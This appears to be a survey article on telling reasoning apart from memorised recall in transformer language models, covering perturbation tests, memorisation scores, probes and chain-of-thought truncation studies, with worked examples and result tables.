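# Detecting reasoning in transformer language models: words, probes and internal features as evidence

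## What counts as reasoning in a transformer, and what could reveal it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it. Nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer. They answer questions in mathematics, programming and law that people answer by reasoning, but their training text contained many such questions with answers. Detecting reasoning means finding out whether a model worked an answer out or reproduced something it had stored. The difference matters in practice because a model that works out its answers is more likely to stay correct when the details of a question change.

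*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" as an example of a multi-hop query, a question whose answer requires chaining two or more facts. A model can complete it in two steps, first identifying the performer as John Lennon and then Lennon's spouse as Yoko Ono. But it can also skip Lennon. The song's title and Ono's name appear close together in many texts, and a model that has stored this association may produce her name from the title and the word "spouse" alone. The output is "Yoko Ono" either way. Asking more questions about famous couples would not reveal which route the model takes, since each could be answered by either one.

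One remedy is to test models on facts that no training text could have linked. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, were trained on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, though they could succeed when one was invented and the other real. Questions about only real facts, such as those about Lennon, could not have revealed this difference.

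A workable definition of reasoning is producing an answer by a computation that uses the particulars of the question and still works when they change. Recall is producing an answer, or a solution pattern, that the model has stored from training, without working it out for this question. *League of LLMs* (2025) examines 280 responses, and in 22 of them a model treated the question as a classic one with a similar template and applied the remembered solution. In one, DeepSeek-R1 tried to write an infinite sum as a product, a technique that works for the Riemann zeta function but fails for the sum in question. These cases were noticed because the answers were wrong, so recall goes unnoticed when the remembered template happens to fit and gives the right answer.

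### The machinery in brief

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two modules. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, which Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write, with some details left out, as

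hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector at some position after layer l, aₗ is the output of attention and mₗ that of the perceptron. The running sum h is the residual stream. Researchers call the numbers in it, and the other internal values that the network computes for a given input, activations. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. One trip through the stack is a forward pass.

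A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass performs the same number of successive operations for an easy question as for a hard one. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, base their account of reasoning on this limit. They define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the search has found so far, and they argue that a single forward pass cannot carry out such a search in general. Writing text overcomes this limit because every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. They cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised transformer that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

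A model's chain of thought, or trace, is the text it writes before its final answer. Researchers first obtained such text by asking for it in the prompt. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought by default because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs). But a model can also take more than one step in a single pass. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that, even without a chain of thought, state-of-the-art models reliably follow chains of five or six links in a benchmark. A model may therefore have reasoned even if it wrote no steps.

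To look inside, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. In the simplest case they record the vector h at one layer and one token position for many labelled examples, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for examples with one label and near 0 for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe that does well on fresh examples shows that the property is readable from the activations. The model may make no use of it.

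### Four working definitions

"The model reasons" stands for at least four different claims in the literature, and each calls for its own test.

Many researchers test whether a model's answer changes correctly when they change the question. If they replace "Imagine" with another song, the answer should become the spouse of whoever sang that one. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) do this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must deduce from their statements who is which. They replace one statement so that the solution changes, then check whether the model finds the new one. The answer should also stay the same when a change is irrelevant. In *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, Radha and Goktas (2025) test this by moving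 the right option to a different position in a multiple-choice list. The main advantage of these tests is that they need no access to the model's interior. Their weakness is that they measure performance on a family of questions, so success on nine variants is only indirect evidence of how the model answered the original.

A definition focused more on the individual answer requires the answer to depend on the written steps. If someone replaces "John Lennon" in the chain of thought with another singer, the final answer should change to that singer's spouse. Nwadike and colleagues propose this kind of edit to test whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the information the model relied on. They distinguish faithfulness from validity, the correctness of the steps, because a model may rely on a bad argument or present a good one that it didn't use.

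Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that a chain of thought adds both meaningful words and extra computation. In some experiments, meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of written steps. So if accuracy falls when an experimenter deletes the trace, the lost computation alone may be the cause. Changing the trace's content while holding the amount of computation fixed could separate the two effects, but few studies have done that. Wang argues in this position paper that the model's internal states are the better default object of study, but grants that many of the supporting interventions on those states also lack matched computation.

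That view leads to a third definition, that reasoning is computing intermediate results inside the model. For the "Imagine" query the intermediate result is Lennon, and Biran and colleagues found that models identify such a linking entity in their early layers and complete the second step in later ones. That order fits the definition well, but *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions with up to four hops and found that the final answer can become readable at an earlier layer than the entities that should lead to it. Anyone who adopts this definition has to decide whether the intermediate result only needs to be present, or must also come before the answer or affect it.

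The last of the four, which has little to do with answers, is that some internal pattern should accompany reasoning and survive rewording. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) require that a candidate signal respond to reasoning but not to other text that merely borrows its phrases, and that it stay stable under paraphrase. Reasoning traces differ from direct answers in vocabulary as well as content, so a feature that detects the word "wait" can be mistaken for one that detects reflection. Even a signal that met these requirements would not establish that the model is reasoning, because the tests present it with text that already contains reasoning, and a model may register that a passage is an argument without carrying one out.

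The same model can count as reasoning under one of these definitions but not another. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles with answers but no steps, then tested them on puzzles with a different number of characters. The models were generally more accurate than they had been before this training. That is good evidence of reasoning if reasoning means following changes in the question, but no evidence if the answer must depend on written steps, because neither the training nor the test included any. The kind of change also matters. On puzzles from their training set, fine-tuned models coped better with new wording than with a new statement that altered the solution, and when the experimenters redefined knights as the ones who lie, accuracy fell almost to zero. Xie and colleagues conclude that memorisation and the ability to solve new puzzles grew together during training.

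A reasoning detector is only as good as the definition behind its labels. Hong and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o score exam questions from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning they require, and split the questions at 0.5. These labels describe the questions, so a probe that reproduces them perfectly may have learned to recognise questions that look as if they need working out. It would then indicate reasoning even where the model had met the exact question in training and recalled the answer. Labels from changed questions describe what a given model did with a given problem. Probes trained on the two sets of labels could both be called "reasoning probes" and still disagree, even if each predicted its own labels very accurately.

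### Why "reasoning or pattern matching" is a matter of degree

A language model learns general rules from its training data, just as it learns the patterns it memorises. This complicates the usual contrast, drawn in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), between memorisation, which replays patterns from the training data, and reasoning, which applies general rules to new problems. Long multiplication, for example, is a pattern, and a person who has learned it can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may need real search to solve the next problem, while the second relies on something like "muscle memory". No particular problem between the fourth and the ten-thousandth marks the change from search to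 muscle memory.

Experiments can measure how widely a model applies a procedure it has learned, and the range can be surprisingly narrow. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For the other group, it contained only single facts. In the best condition, the models correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about the first group but only 1% about the second, although they answered 82% of single-fact questions about the second group. Their success with the first group resembles reasoning in that the questions were new and the models combined facts to answer them. But what they had learned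 was tied to the people for whom they had seen combinations, and Karmim and colleagues describe it as associations with particular individuals rather than a reusable method. The models are tiny by present standards, so the result illustrates a possibility but is weak evidence about large systems.

Some researchers measure reasoning as a matter of degree. Radha and Goktas treat each response as a mixture of reasoning, memorisation and guessing, in proportions that vary by question. They find mixtures more often than pure cases when GPT-4o-mini answers a set of hard science questions, though they acknowledge that responses could be divided in other ways. Hong and colleagues find that coding tasks fall near the boundary between their reasoning and recall questions.

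Human reasoning is not a clear standard for comparison either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. Both groups readily judged that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on. When the soup was on the table instead, both often missed that it would get colder. People averaged 71% correct. Inattention does not explain their errors, because participants in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same item again. Studdiford and Lupyan also intervened on individual neurons in the models and found that neurons responding to a scenario's specific content contributed more to the human-like answers than neurons responding to its abstract structure. They think both people and models ordinarily solve such problems by pattern matching.

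Model answers resembled human ones less for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which scored 90% and 87%, well above the participants. Still, anyone who treats a single content-driven error as proof that a model cannot reason would have to say the same of most people. It is more useful to specify the changes under which a procedure keeps working.

### Cues, and the order of the work

A cue is anything observable that someone takes as a sign of reasoning. Lexical cues are words and phrases, especially reasoning markers such as "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively". Structural cues are features of the trace's shape, such as its length, the order of its steps or a return to an earlier step. Internal cues are patterns in the activations, which researchers read with probes or tools that break activations into components. Lexical cues are easy to collect, but a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.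 Structural cues require a trace that someone has divided into steps. Internal cues require access to the model's activations, which, as Nwadike and colleagues note, the developers of many frontier systems do not share.

Researchers need to define reasoning first, because the definition determines what counts as a mistake. They then need labels that match the definition. If they define reasoning by how answers respond to changes in the question, they have to run the model on altered questions and record which answers follow the changes. Sorting the questions by subject would not be enough. They have a basis for choosing a cue only after they have these labels.

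The next step is to rule out confounds, properties that vary together with reasoning in the data. If every reasoning example were an arithmetic problem like (5+2)*3 and every recall example asked for a capital city, a detector that responds to digits would score perfectly. If the cue still separates reasoning from recall in a better-balanced comparison, researchers can test whether it has a causal role. They can edit the written step, or add a direction to the activations (steering) or remove one (ablation), and see whether the answer changes as it should. After that, it makes sense to use the detector to monitor new answers, where its errors will be harder to notice because there are no labels to check against.

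## Changing the question to separate reasoning from recall

An experimenter can get labels from behaviour by running a model on a question, changing the question, and running the model again. Many such tests start from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school mathematics problems. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. If the ducks lay 17 eggs instead, she earns $20. A model that works the problem out should now answer 20, while a model that has stored the original answer may still answer 18.

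### Two kinds of variant

The test needs edits that change the correct answer and rewordings that don't. An edit might replace 16 with 17 or reverse a condition. For example, if Janet buys three extra eggs to sell instead of eating three, she earns $30. A rewording might rename Janet or reorder the sentences. A model that is reasoning should change its answer after the edit and keep it after the rewording. A model that is recalling should repeat the old answer after the edit, and may fail to recognise the reworded problem and get it wrong.

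Rewording a question and changing its numbers can each fail to detect a form of recall. A rewording usually keeps all the numbers, which may be enough for the model to recall a stored answer, so a stable answer is only weak evidence of reasoning. When a number changes, a model that has stored the pattern "subtract twice, then multiply" can still apply it, to 17 eggs as easily as to 16. Reversing a condition detects this kind of recall because the stored pattern then gives a wrong answer.

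In practice the work has five steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers a program can recompute after a change.
2. Run the model several times on each original and keep the questions it solves reliably. Questions it cannot solve give no evidence either way.
3. Make at least one edit and one rewording of each question, compute the new answers, and check that every variant still has a single correct answer.
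4. Run the model on the variants with the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit, and run the originals once more for comparison.
5. Record whether the model gave the new answer, the old answer or some other one.

A question is labeled "reasoning" if the model gives the new correct answer after the edit and still gives the original answer after the rewording. It is labeled "recall" if the model gives the old answer after the edit. Any other result fits neither label, and it is safest to leave that question out. Many studies record only whether an answer is right or wrong, so they don't distinguish a recalled answer from a multiplication mistake. The labels apply only to the model tested, since another model may have been trained on different questions.

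### The memorisation score

Xie and colleagues built a score from this idea for their Knights and Knaves puzzles. A program alters each puzzle and works out the new solution. The score is

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

where Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, so that Acc is 0.8. After the change it still solves 56 of those 80, so CR is 0.7 and the score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Counting gives the same result, because the model solved 24 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

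A higher score is stronger evidence of memorisation, but a low one is ambiguous, because a model that solves only 5 puzzles out of 100 cannot score above 0.05, however it solved them. Xie and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high. Middling scores are ambiguous too. A model that solves 24 puzzles out of 100 and fails all of them after the change also scores 0.24, although its behaviour is far worse than that of the model in the example. Reports of the score should therefore include Acc and CR.

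The two factors can also move in opposite directions. As Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, it failed a smaller share of its solved training puzzles when they were changed, but its memorisation score on those puzzles rose because its accuracy was also rising. For example, if accuracy rises from 0.4 to 1 while the share failed after a change falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.5. Fine-tuned models reached scores of about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters.

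The memorisation score does not distinguish between a model that has stored the solution to a particular puzzle and one that has a fixed association with a word in it. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars, Llama3-8B's memorisation score on its training puzzles was about 0.8, much higher than under other changes. They suspect that the model had a fixed association between knights and honesty.

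For a single puzzle that the model has solved, the score can only be 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues use this score to label individual puzzles, with 0 meaning reasoning and 1 meaning memorisation.

### Right answers without a chain of thought

A memorisation check is especially important when a model answers correctly before writing any steps. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They cut off each model's chain of thought at various points and made it answer at once. Their easier questions came from MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. With no chain of thought, the largest model answered about a fifth of these problems correctly in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

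To measure success that came before the answer appeared in writing, they computed a latent reasoning score,

LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

where a(r) is the model's accuracy when it sees a fraction r of its trace, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in that visible part. The largest model scored 0.53 on MGSM in English and 0.30 in Swahili, but only 0.06 on English problems from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. Latent reasoning would explain this pattern if it works best on easy problems in well-resourced languages. But so would memorisation. GSM8K dates from 2021, and its English originals have probably circulated more widely than Swahili translations or the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025.

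To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues took the MGSM questions that a model had answered correctly without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each question slightly, usually by 1 or 2. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword and reorder the text while keeping every number. When a number had been changed, the largest model without a trace still gave the old answer to 32% of the English questions and 37% of the Swahili ones. When it could write a new trace, these shares fell to 20% and 22%. The same model answered 81% of the reworded English questions correctly without a trace and 99% with one. The smallest model did worse in Swahili. Without a trace, it gave the old answer to 52% of the questions with a changed number and solved 45% of the reworded ones.

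Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recomputed them. The rewording results fit this conclusion, though they would also fit models recalling a stored answer when they see the same numbers. The number edits are harder to interpret. About 10% of them left the correct answer unchanged, so some answers counted as recall were correct. Because the edits were so small, a model that only estimates could also hit the old answer by chance in one of ten attempts. The 32% is therefore an upper bound on memorisation. The other 68% may include failures as well as reasoning, because the study did not check whether the models found the new answer, and a model that gave an unrelated wrong number counted as not recalling.

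### Older tests and their successors

The tests that made this approach well known used models that are now old. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules, such as a spatial task with rotated directions. A separate check tested whether the model understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed, but it and the other models did substantially worse under the new rules, though mostly better than chance.

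In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. They also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, which they took as evidence of pattern matching. They did not release the questions with the added clauses, so Qu and Gomes rebuilt the test in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one. Qu and Gomes also wrote harmless sentences of matching length, some with the same numbers as the irrelevant clause and some with no numbers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their steps.

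| Model | Harmless sentence, no numbers | Harmless sentence, same numbers | Irrelevant clause | One more step required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.0 | −5.2 | −17.1 | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.3 | −7.6 | −30.3 | −9.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −0.5 | −2.1 | −15.6 | −4.0 |

The irrelevant clause still lowers accuracy, although much less than in the worst case from 2024. Adding sentences without numbers barely changed accuracy, so length does not explain the drop. Adding a necessary step lowered accuracy less than adding the irrelevant clause did, so greater complexity alone does not explain it either.

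Qu and Gomes also looked for the source of the failures inside Llama-3.3-70B. When they doubled the output of a group of attention components that tended to counteract the distracting clause, the model solved 51% of the problems it had previously got wrong, compared with 19% when they doubled randomly chosen components. This supports their view that the clause disrupts a working computation when the model plans its operations. If they are right, failing the irrelevant-clause test is poor evidence that the model was only recalling. However, all three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

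Some newer models cope better with altered problems. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 variants and ran four models on them. The stronger models handled rewording well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context, but GPT-4o-mini failed when it was added. All four models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, giving a solution instead of pointing out the impossibility. All four also failed when added instructions contradicted the task, although that may have more to do with how models rank instructions than with recall.

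Reasoning models also make mistakes when an edit reverses or alters a condition in a question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, tested ten of these models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, on 158 short Chinese questions that another team had subtly altered. Average accuracy was 28%, and no model exceeded 34%. For example, when a side is removed from a square, the expected number of corners is four, but models tended to answer five, which would be right if a corner had been cut off. Errors like this look very much like recall of a familiar puzzle. The average is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how much the edits reduced accuracy, or how many of the wrong answers were familiar ones rather than other mistakes.

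*MemoReason* (2026) offers a better-controlled comparison. Nine models answered questions about documents, first with the real people and places and then with invented ones. All nine did significantly worse on the invented documents when the replacement changed the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. Unfamiliar names alone should lower scores on both sets of questions, so interference from stored knowledge is the more likely explanation. The effect was modest, though. On arithmetic questions with changed answers, six models' scores dropped significantly, by between 4.7% and 7.2%.

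*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) reports mixed results from changing the premises of formal logic problems given to models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. With a chain of thought, three of five models were about as accurate on counterfactual premises as on ordinary ones. When the models translated the problems into logical formulas and a theorem prover did the deduction, accuracy changed by less than 5% for every model. This is expected, because the prover has no knowledge of the world to interfere with the deduction.

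The most recent frontier models have done well on variants that keep the original answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or weaving two problems together, and told the models how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while some open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. This is good evidence that the frontier models can follow a decoding rule, but weaker evidence that they reason about the mathematics, because a model that decodes a published problem may then recognise it and recall the answer.

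### Other causes of failure and success

Variants of a problem are often harder as well as new. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote GSM8K problems with longer numbers, decimals or binary notation, and the accuracy of OLMo 2 13B fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. They interpret this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. But when they gave the model only the equations from such problems, without the story, its accuracy also fell, from 89.8% to 39.3%, so most of the loss could come from the calculations. A useful control is a new variant with numbers of the same size and the same number of steps. Another is to vary each source of difficulty separately, as *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) does by distinguishing the clauses that determine the answer to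 a logical problem from surplus ones.

Even when the difficulty is the same, a model may choose the right method and then miscalculate. In an example from Qu and Gomes, fog spreads 3 miles every 398 minutes, and the model must work out how long the fog takes to cover a city 42 miles across. With some randomly chosen attention components switched off, Llama-3.3-70B planned the calculation correctly but answered 5,570 minutes instead of 5,572. This answer is wrong under exact matching but would be correct under Golsefid's rule, which accepts errors below 0.1%. That tolerance makes no difference for small whole numbers, so someone still has to read a sample of the wrong answers to see what went wrong. Golikov and colleagues avoid changing the numbers partly for this reason, but then they can't check whether the model repeats the answer to the original question.

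Rewording a problem can change its meaning. Liu and colleagues automatically rejected any rewording whose numbers differed from the original, but a rewording can keep every number and still alter how they relate. Gemini's answers to the original and reworded versions of their problems agreed 94% to 97% of the time in English and as little as 87% of the time in Telugu, though some of the mismatches may be Gemini's own errors. Golsefid adds a check that the new text implies the original and has a language model judge whether the meaning is the same.

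A more basic difficulty with irrelevant clauses is that they can mislead a solver who isn't recalling an answer. Qu and Gomes wanted clauses that had no bearing on the answer but were plausible enough to distract. If the added clause is that four of Janet's eggs are small, a solver who makes the unwarranted assumption that nobody buys small eggs will subtract them. The more plausible a distractor is, the more likely it is that a careful reader could disagree about its relevance. Expert edits carry a similar risk when they exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. In one example from the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), such edits cut gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on a single problem from 70% to 20% without changing the answer. This shows how much chosen edits can lower a model's accuracy, but is little evidence of its average behaviour.

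Sampling noise alone can produce a memorisation score. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions on any attempt. It will solve about 80 of them, and if it is given the same questions again, it will solve about 64 of those 80. Its score is then about 0.16, two thirds of the 0.24 in the earlier example. The original questions therefore need a second run. The way Liu and colleagues selected questions makes the problem worse, because a question that a model solves in only 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Such a question can easily enter the test set, and the model can then fail it when it is repeated unchanged.

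This objection does not undermine larger effects. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors cut GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%, even when the model wrote out its steps. Chance is very unlikely to produce a 20-point gap on that many questions, but it could produce a gap of 3 or 4 points. Variants made from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so testing 100 variants of a single problem provides much less evidence than testing 100 different problems. Qu and Gomes allow for this by averaging within each template before computing their margins of error.

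Some failures don't show whether a model reasons or recalls. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised problems that Golikov and colleagues gave it, and they counted any answer that ran past the length limit as wrong. High scores can also mislead, especially on yes-or-no questions. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, models could score well by answering "yes" too often when asked whether a set of logical conditions could all be true together. To prevent this, the evaluation required an assignment of true and false values that a program could check.

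Finally, variants can enter the training data. Once a test and its answers are public, a later model may have seen them, so it may answer an edited question correctly from recall. Generating fresh variants helps, particularly when many are possible. Xie and colleagues estimate that there are around 10²⁴ distinct puzzles with eight characters. However, a model can still learn to solve that type of puzzle. After fine-tuning on the answers to 10,000 such puzzles, without the steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. It could not have memorized the answers to the new puzzles, but after this training, solving another one shows less about how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. Outsiders cannot tell how much exposure of this kind most models have had, because the developers do not publish the training data.

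### The reply that people falter too

A natural objection to all these tests is that people also falter when a familiar problem changes. Xie and colleagues compare a model to a student who prepares for an exam without grasping the principles and fails when a practised problem is slightly altered.

People made errors in Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios, which is already a reason not to treat one failure as proof that a model cannot reason. The reply extends this point to a fall in accuracy, which can't be called unusually large without a human baseline. That baseline has to come from people who attempt the same variants with enough time, and with pen and paper if the model may write out its steps. Showing that people sometimes fail is not enough, since they may be tired or in a hurry.

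The reply does not settle how the model produced a particular answer. The student in the comparison fails because of memorisation, which is what Xie and colleagues designed their score to detect. If a model says that Janet still earns $18 when her ducks lay 17 eggs, some people would make the same mistake, but that does not mean that the model reasoned its way to the answer. Nor does it help someone who has to rely on the model when the details of a problem change.

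## Finding when the answer forms and which written steps matter

Changing the question can show that a model worked out its answer, but not where in its chain of thought the answer came from. Suppose a model solves the problem about Janet's ducks like this:

1. Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs a day.
2. That leaves 16 − 7 = 9 eggs.
3. She earns 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.
4. Wait, let me check. 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18.
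5. The answer is 18.

The model may have needed steps 1 to 3 to reach 18, or it may have had the answer before it wrote anything. The text would look the same either way. To tell these cases apart, researchers cut the trace short, alter the numbers in a step, or remove a step, and then check whether the answer changes.

### Three interventions on a trace

Cutting the trace shows what the model would answer partway through. The procedure is:

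1. Let the model write its full trace and record the final answer.
2. Split the trace into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs.
3. Give the model the question and only the first few steps, close the reasoning section, and add an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. Record the forced answer, which is whatever the model writes next, and its probability.
5. Repeat for every cut, from no steps at all to the full trace.

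If the forced answer is 18 only from step 3 onwards, the first three steps probably contributed to it. If it is 18 with no steps, the model could have reached that answer without the trace.

A forced answer may differ from the one the model would have given on its own. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the words added to force an answer push a model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. The interruption can also make the answer worse. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with a probe in *Reasoning Theater*, using small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the trace, even though the model had more reasoning to draw on by then.

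A length limit can cut a trace short by accident. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tests whether thinking keeps a model from committing to a wrong answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to help, because the model committed to the wrong answer in only 45–95% of cases, depending on the condition. But 31 of the 35 traces without a commitment had run out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the range rose to 85–100% and the apparent benefit disappeared.

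Altering the numbers in a written step tests whether the model uses them. The experimenter changes "16 − 7 = 9" to "16 − 7 = 10" without changing the wording, then forces the model to answer. If the answer changes from 18 to 20, the model has used the altered step. If it stays at 18, the model may have ignored the step, or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

A changed answer can mislead too, because the model may be copying the last answer it sees. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems that ended with a line such as "The answer is 18". Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted the answer line and repeated the test, corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the original drop therefore came from corrupting the answer line rather than the calculations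 before it.

In another test, Garcia kept the correct reasoning but put a wrong answer on the last line. Accuracy was at or near zero for models with about 7 billion parameters, but Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. Garcia recommends three checks for any corruption study: ask the question without a trace, note where the format places the answer, and corrupt each part of the trace in turn. The first check shows whether the model can answer without the trace, which could explain why its answer survives corruption.

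Removing a step tests whether the model can do without it. This works for steps without numbers, but redundancy can hide a step's importance. Steps 2 and 4 both contain the 9, so the model can still find it if the experimenter removes either one. Each step then looks dispensable, although the model may need one of the two. Removing a step also removes computation, as Wang pointed out about deleting whole traces.

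### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of a trace to find where the answer settles. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on four datasets: MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options). Their step confidence pᵢ is the probability of the model's preferred answer after i sentences, measured on the answer's first token. With p₀ for no trace and pₙ for the full trace, they set a threshold halfway between the two,

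τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

and assign each step to one of three stages:

- no-guess, if pᵢ is at or below τ
- mid-guess, if pᵢ is above τ but the forced answer differs from the final answer
- final-guess, if pᵢ is above τ and the forced answer matches the final answer

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. Suppose the confidence in Janet's problem is 0.2 with no trace, then 0.25, 0.3, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 after steps 1 to 5. The threshold is 0.6, and the boundary is step 3, where confidence rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

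In 3,119 MATH-500 traces by gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, which is evidence that the model commits suddenly. The definition alone cannot show this, because every trace has a largest rise, even one in which confidence grows steadily.

The boundary came well before the end of most traces. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before the boundary, many traces contained mid-guesses that the model later abandoned. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, traces with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. When the model solved the same problem several times, it tended to make the same mid-guesses, which suggests that they come from the problem rather than from noise.

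Measuring confidence on only the first token of an answer can produce false matches, which anyone repeating the procedure should check for. If the final answer is 49 but the model would currently answer 420, both may start with the token "4", and the model will appear to have reached 49 already. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with such collisions, which made up about 9% of all traces but 57% of Gemma 4's traces on AIME.

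Finding the boundary this way is expensive, since a trace of 200 sentences needs 201 forced answers. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained attention probes to predict the stage from activations. An ordinary probe reads one position, while an attention probe learns how much weight to give to each of many positions before it classifies. In their version,

αⱼ ∝ exp(w · hⱼ)  and  c = Σⱼ αⱼVhⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation at the end of sentence j, w and V hold learned weights, and the shares αⱼ add up to 1. A small classifier then predicts the stage from c and the activation of the current sentence. The probe sees only recent sentences and none that come later, so it can run while the model is writing. It fires when it predicts "final-guess" twice in a row. The probes learned from MATH-500 traces and then faced new MATH-500 questions and the other three datasets.

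| Model | Test data | Detected | Fired too early | Never fired | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other three | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–23% |
| Gemma 4 26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Other three | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% |
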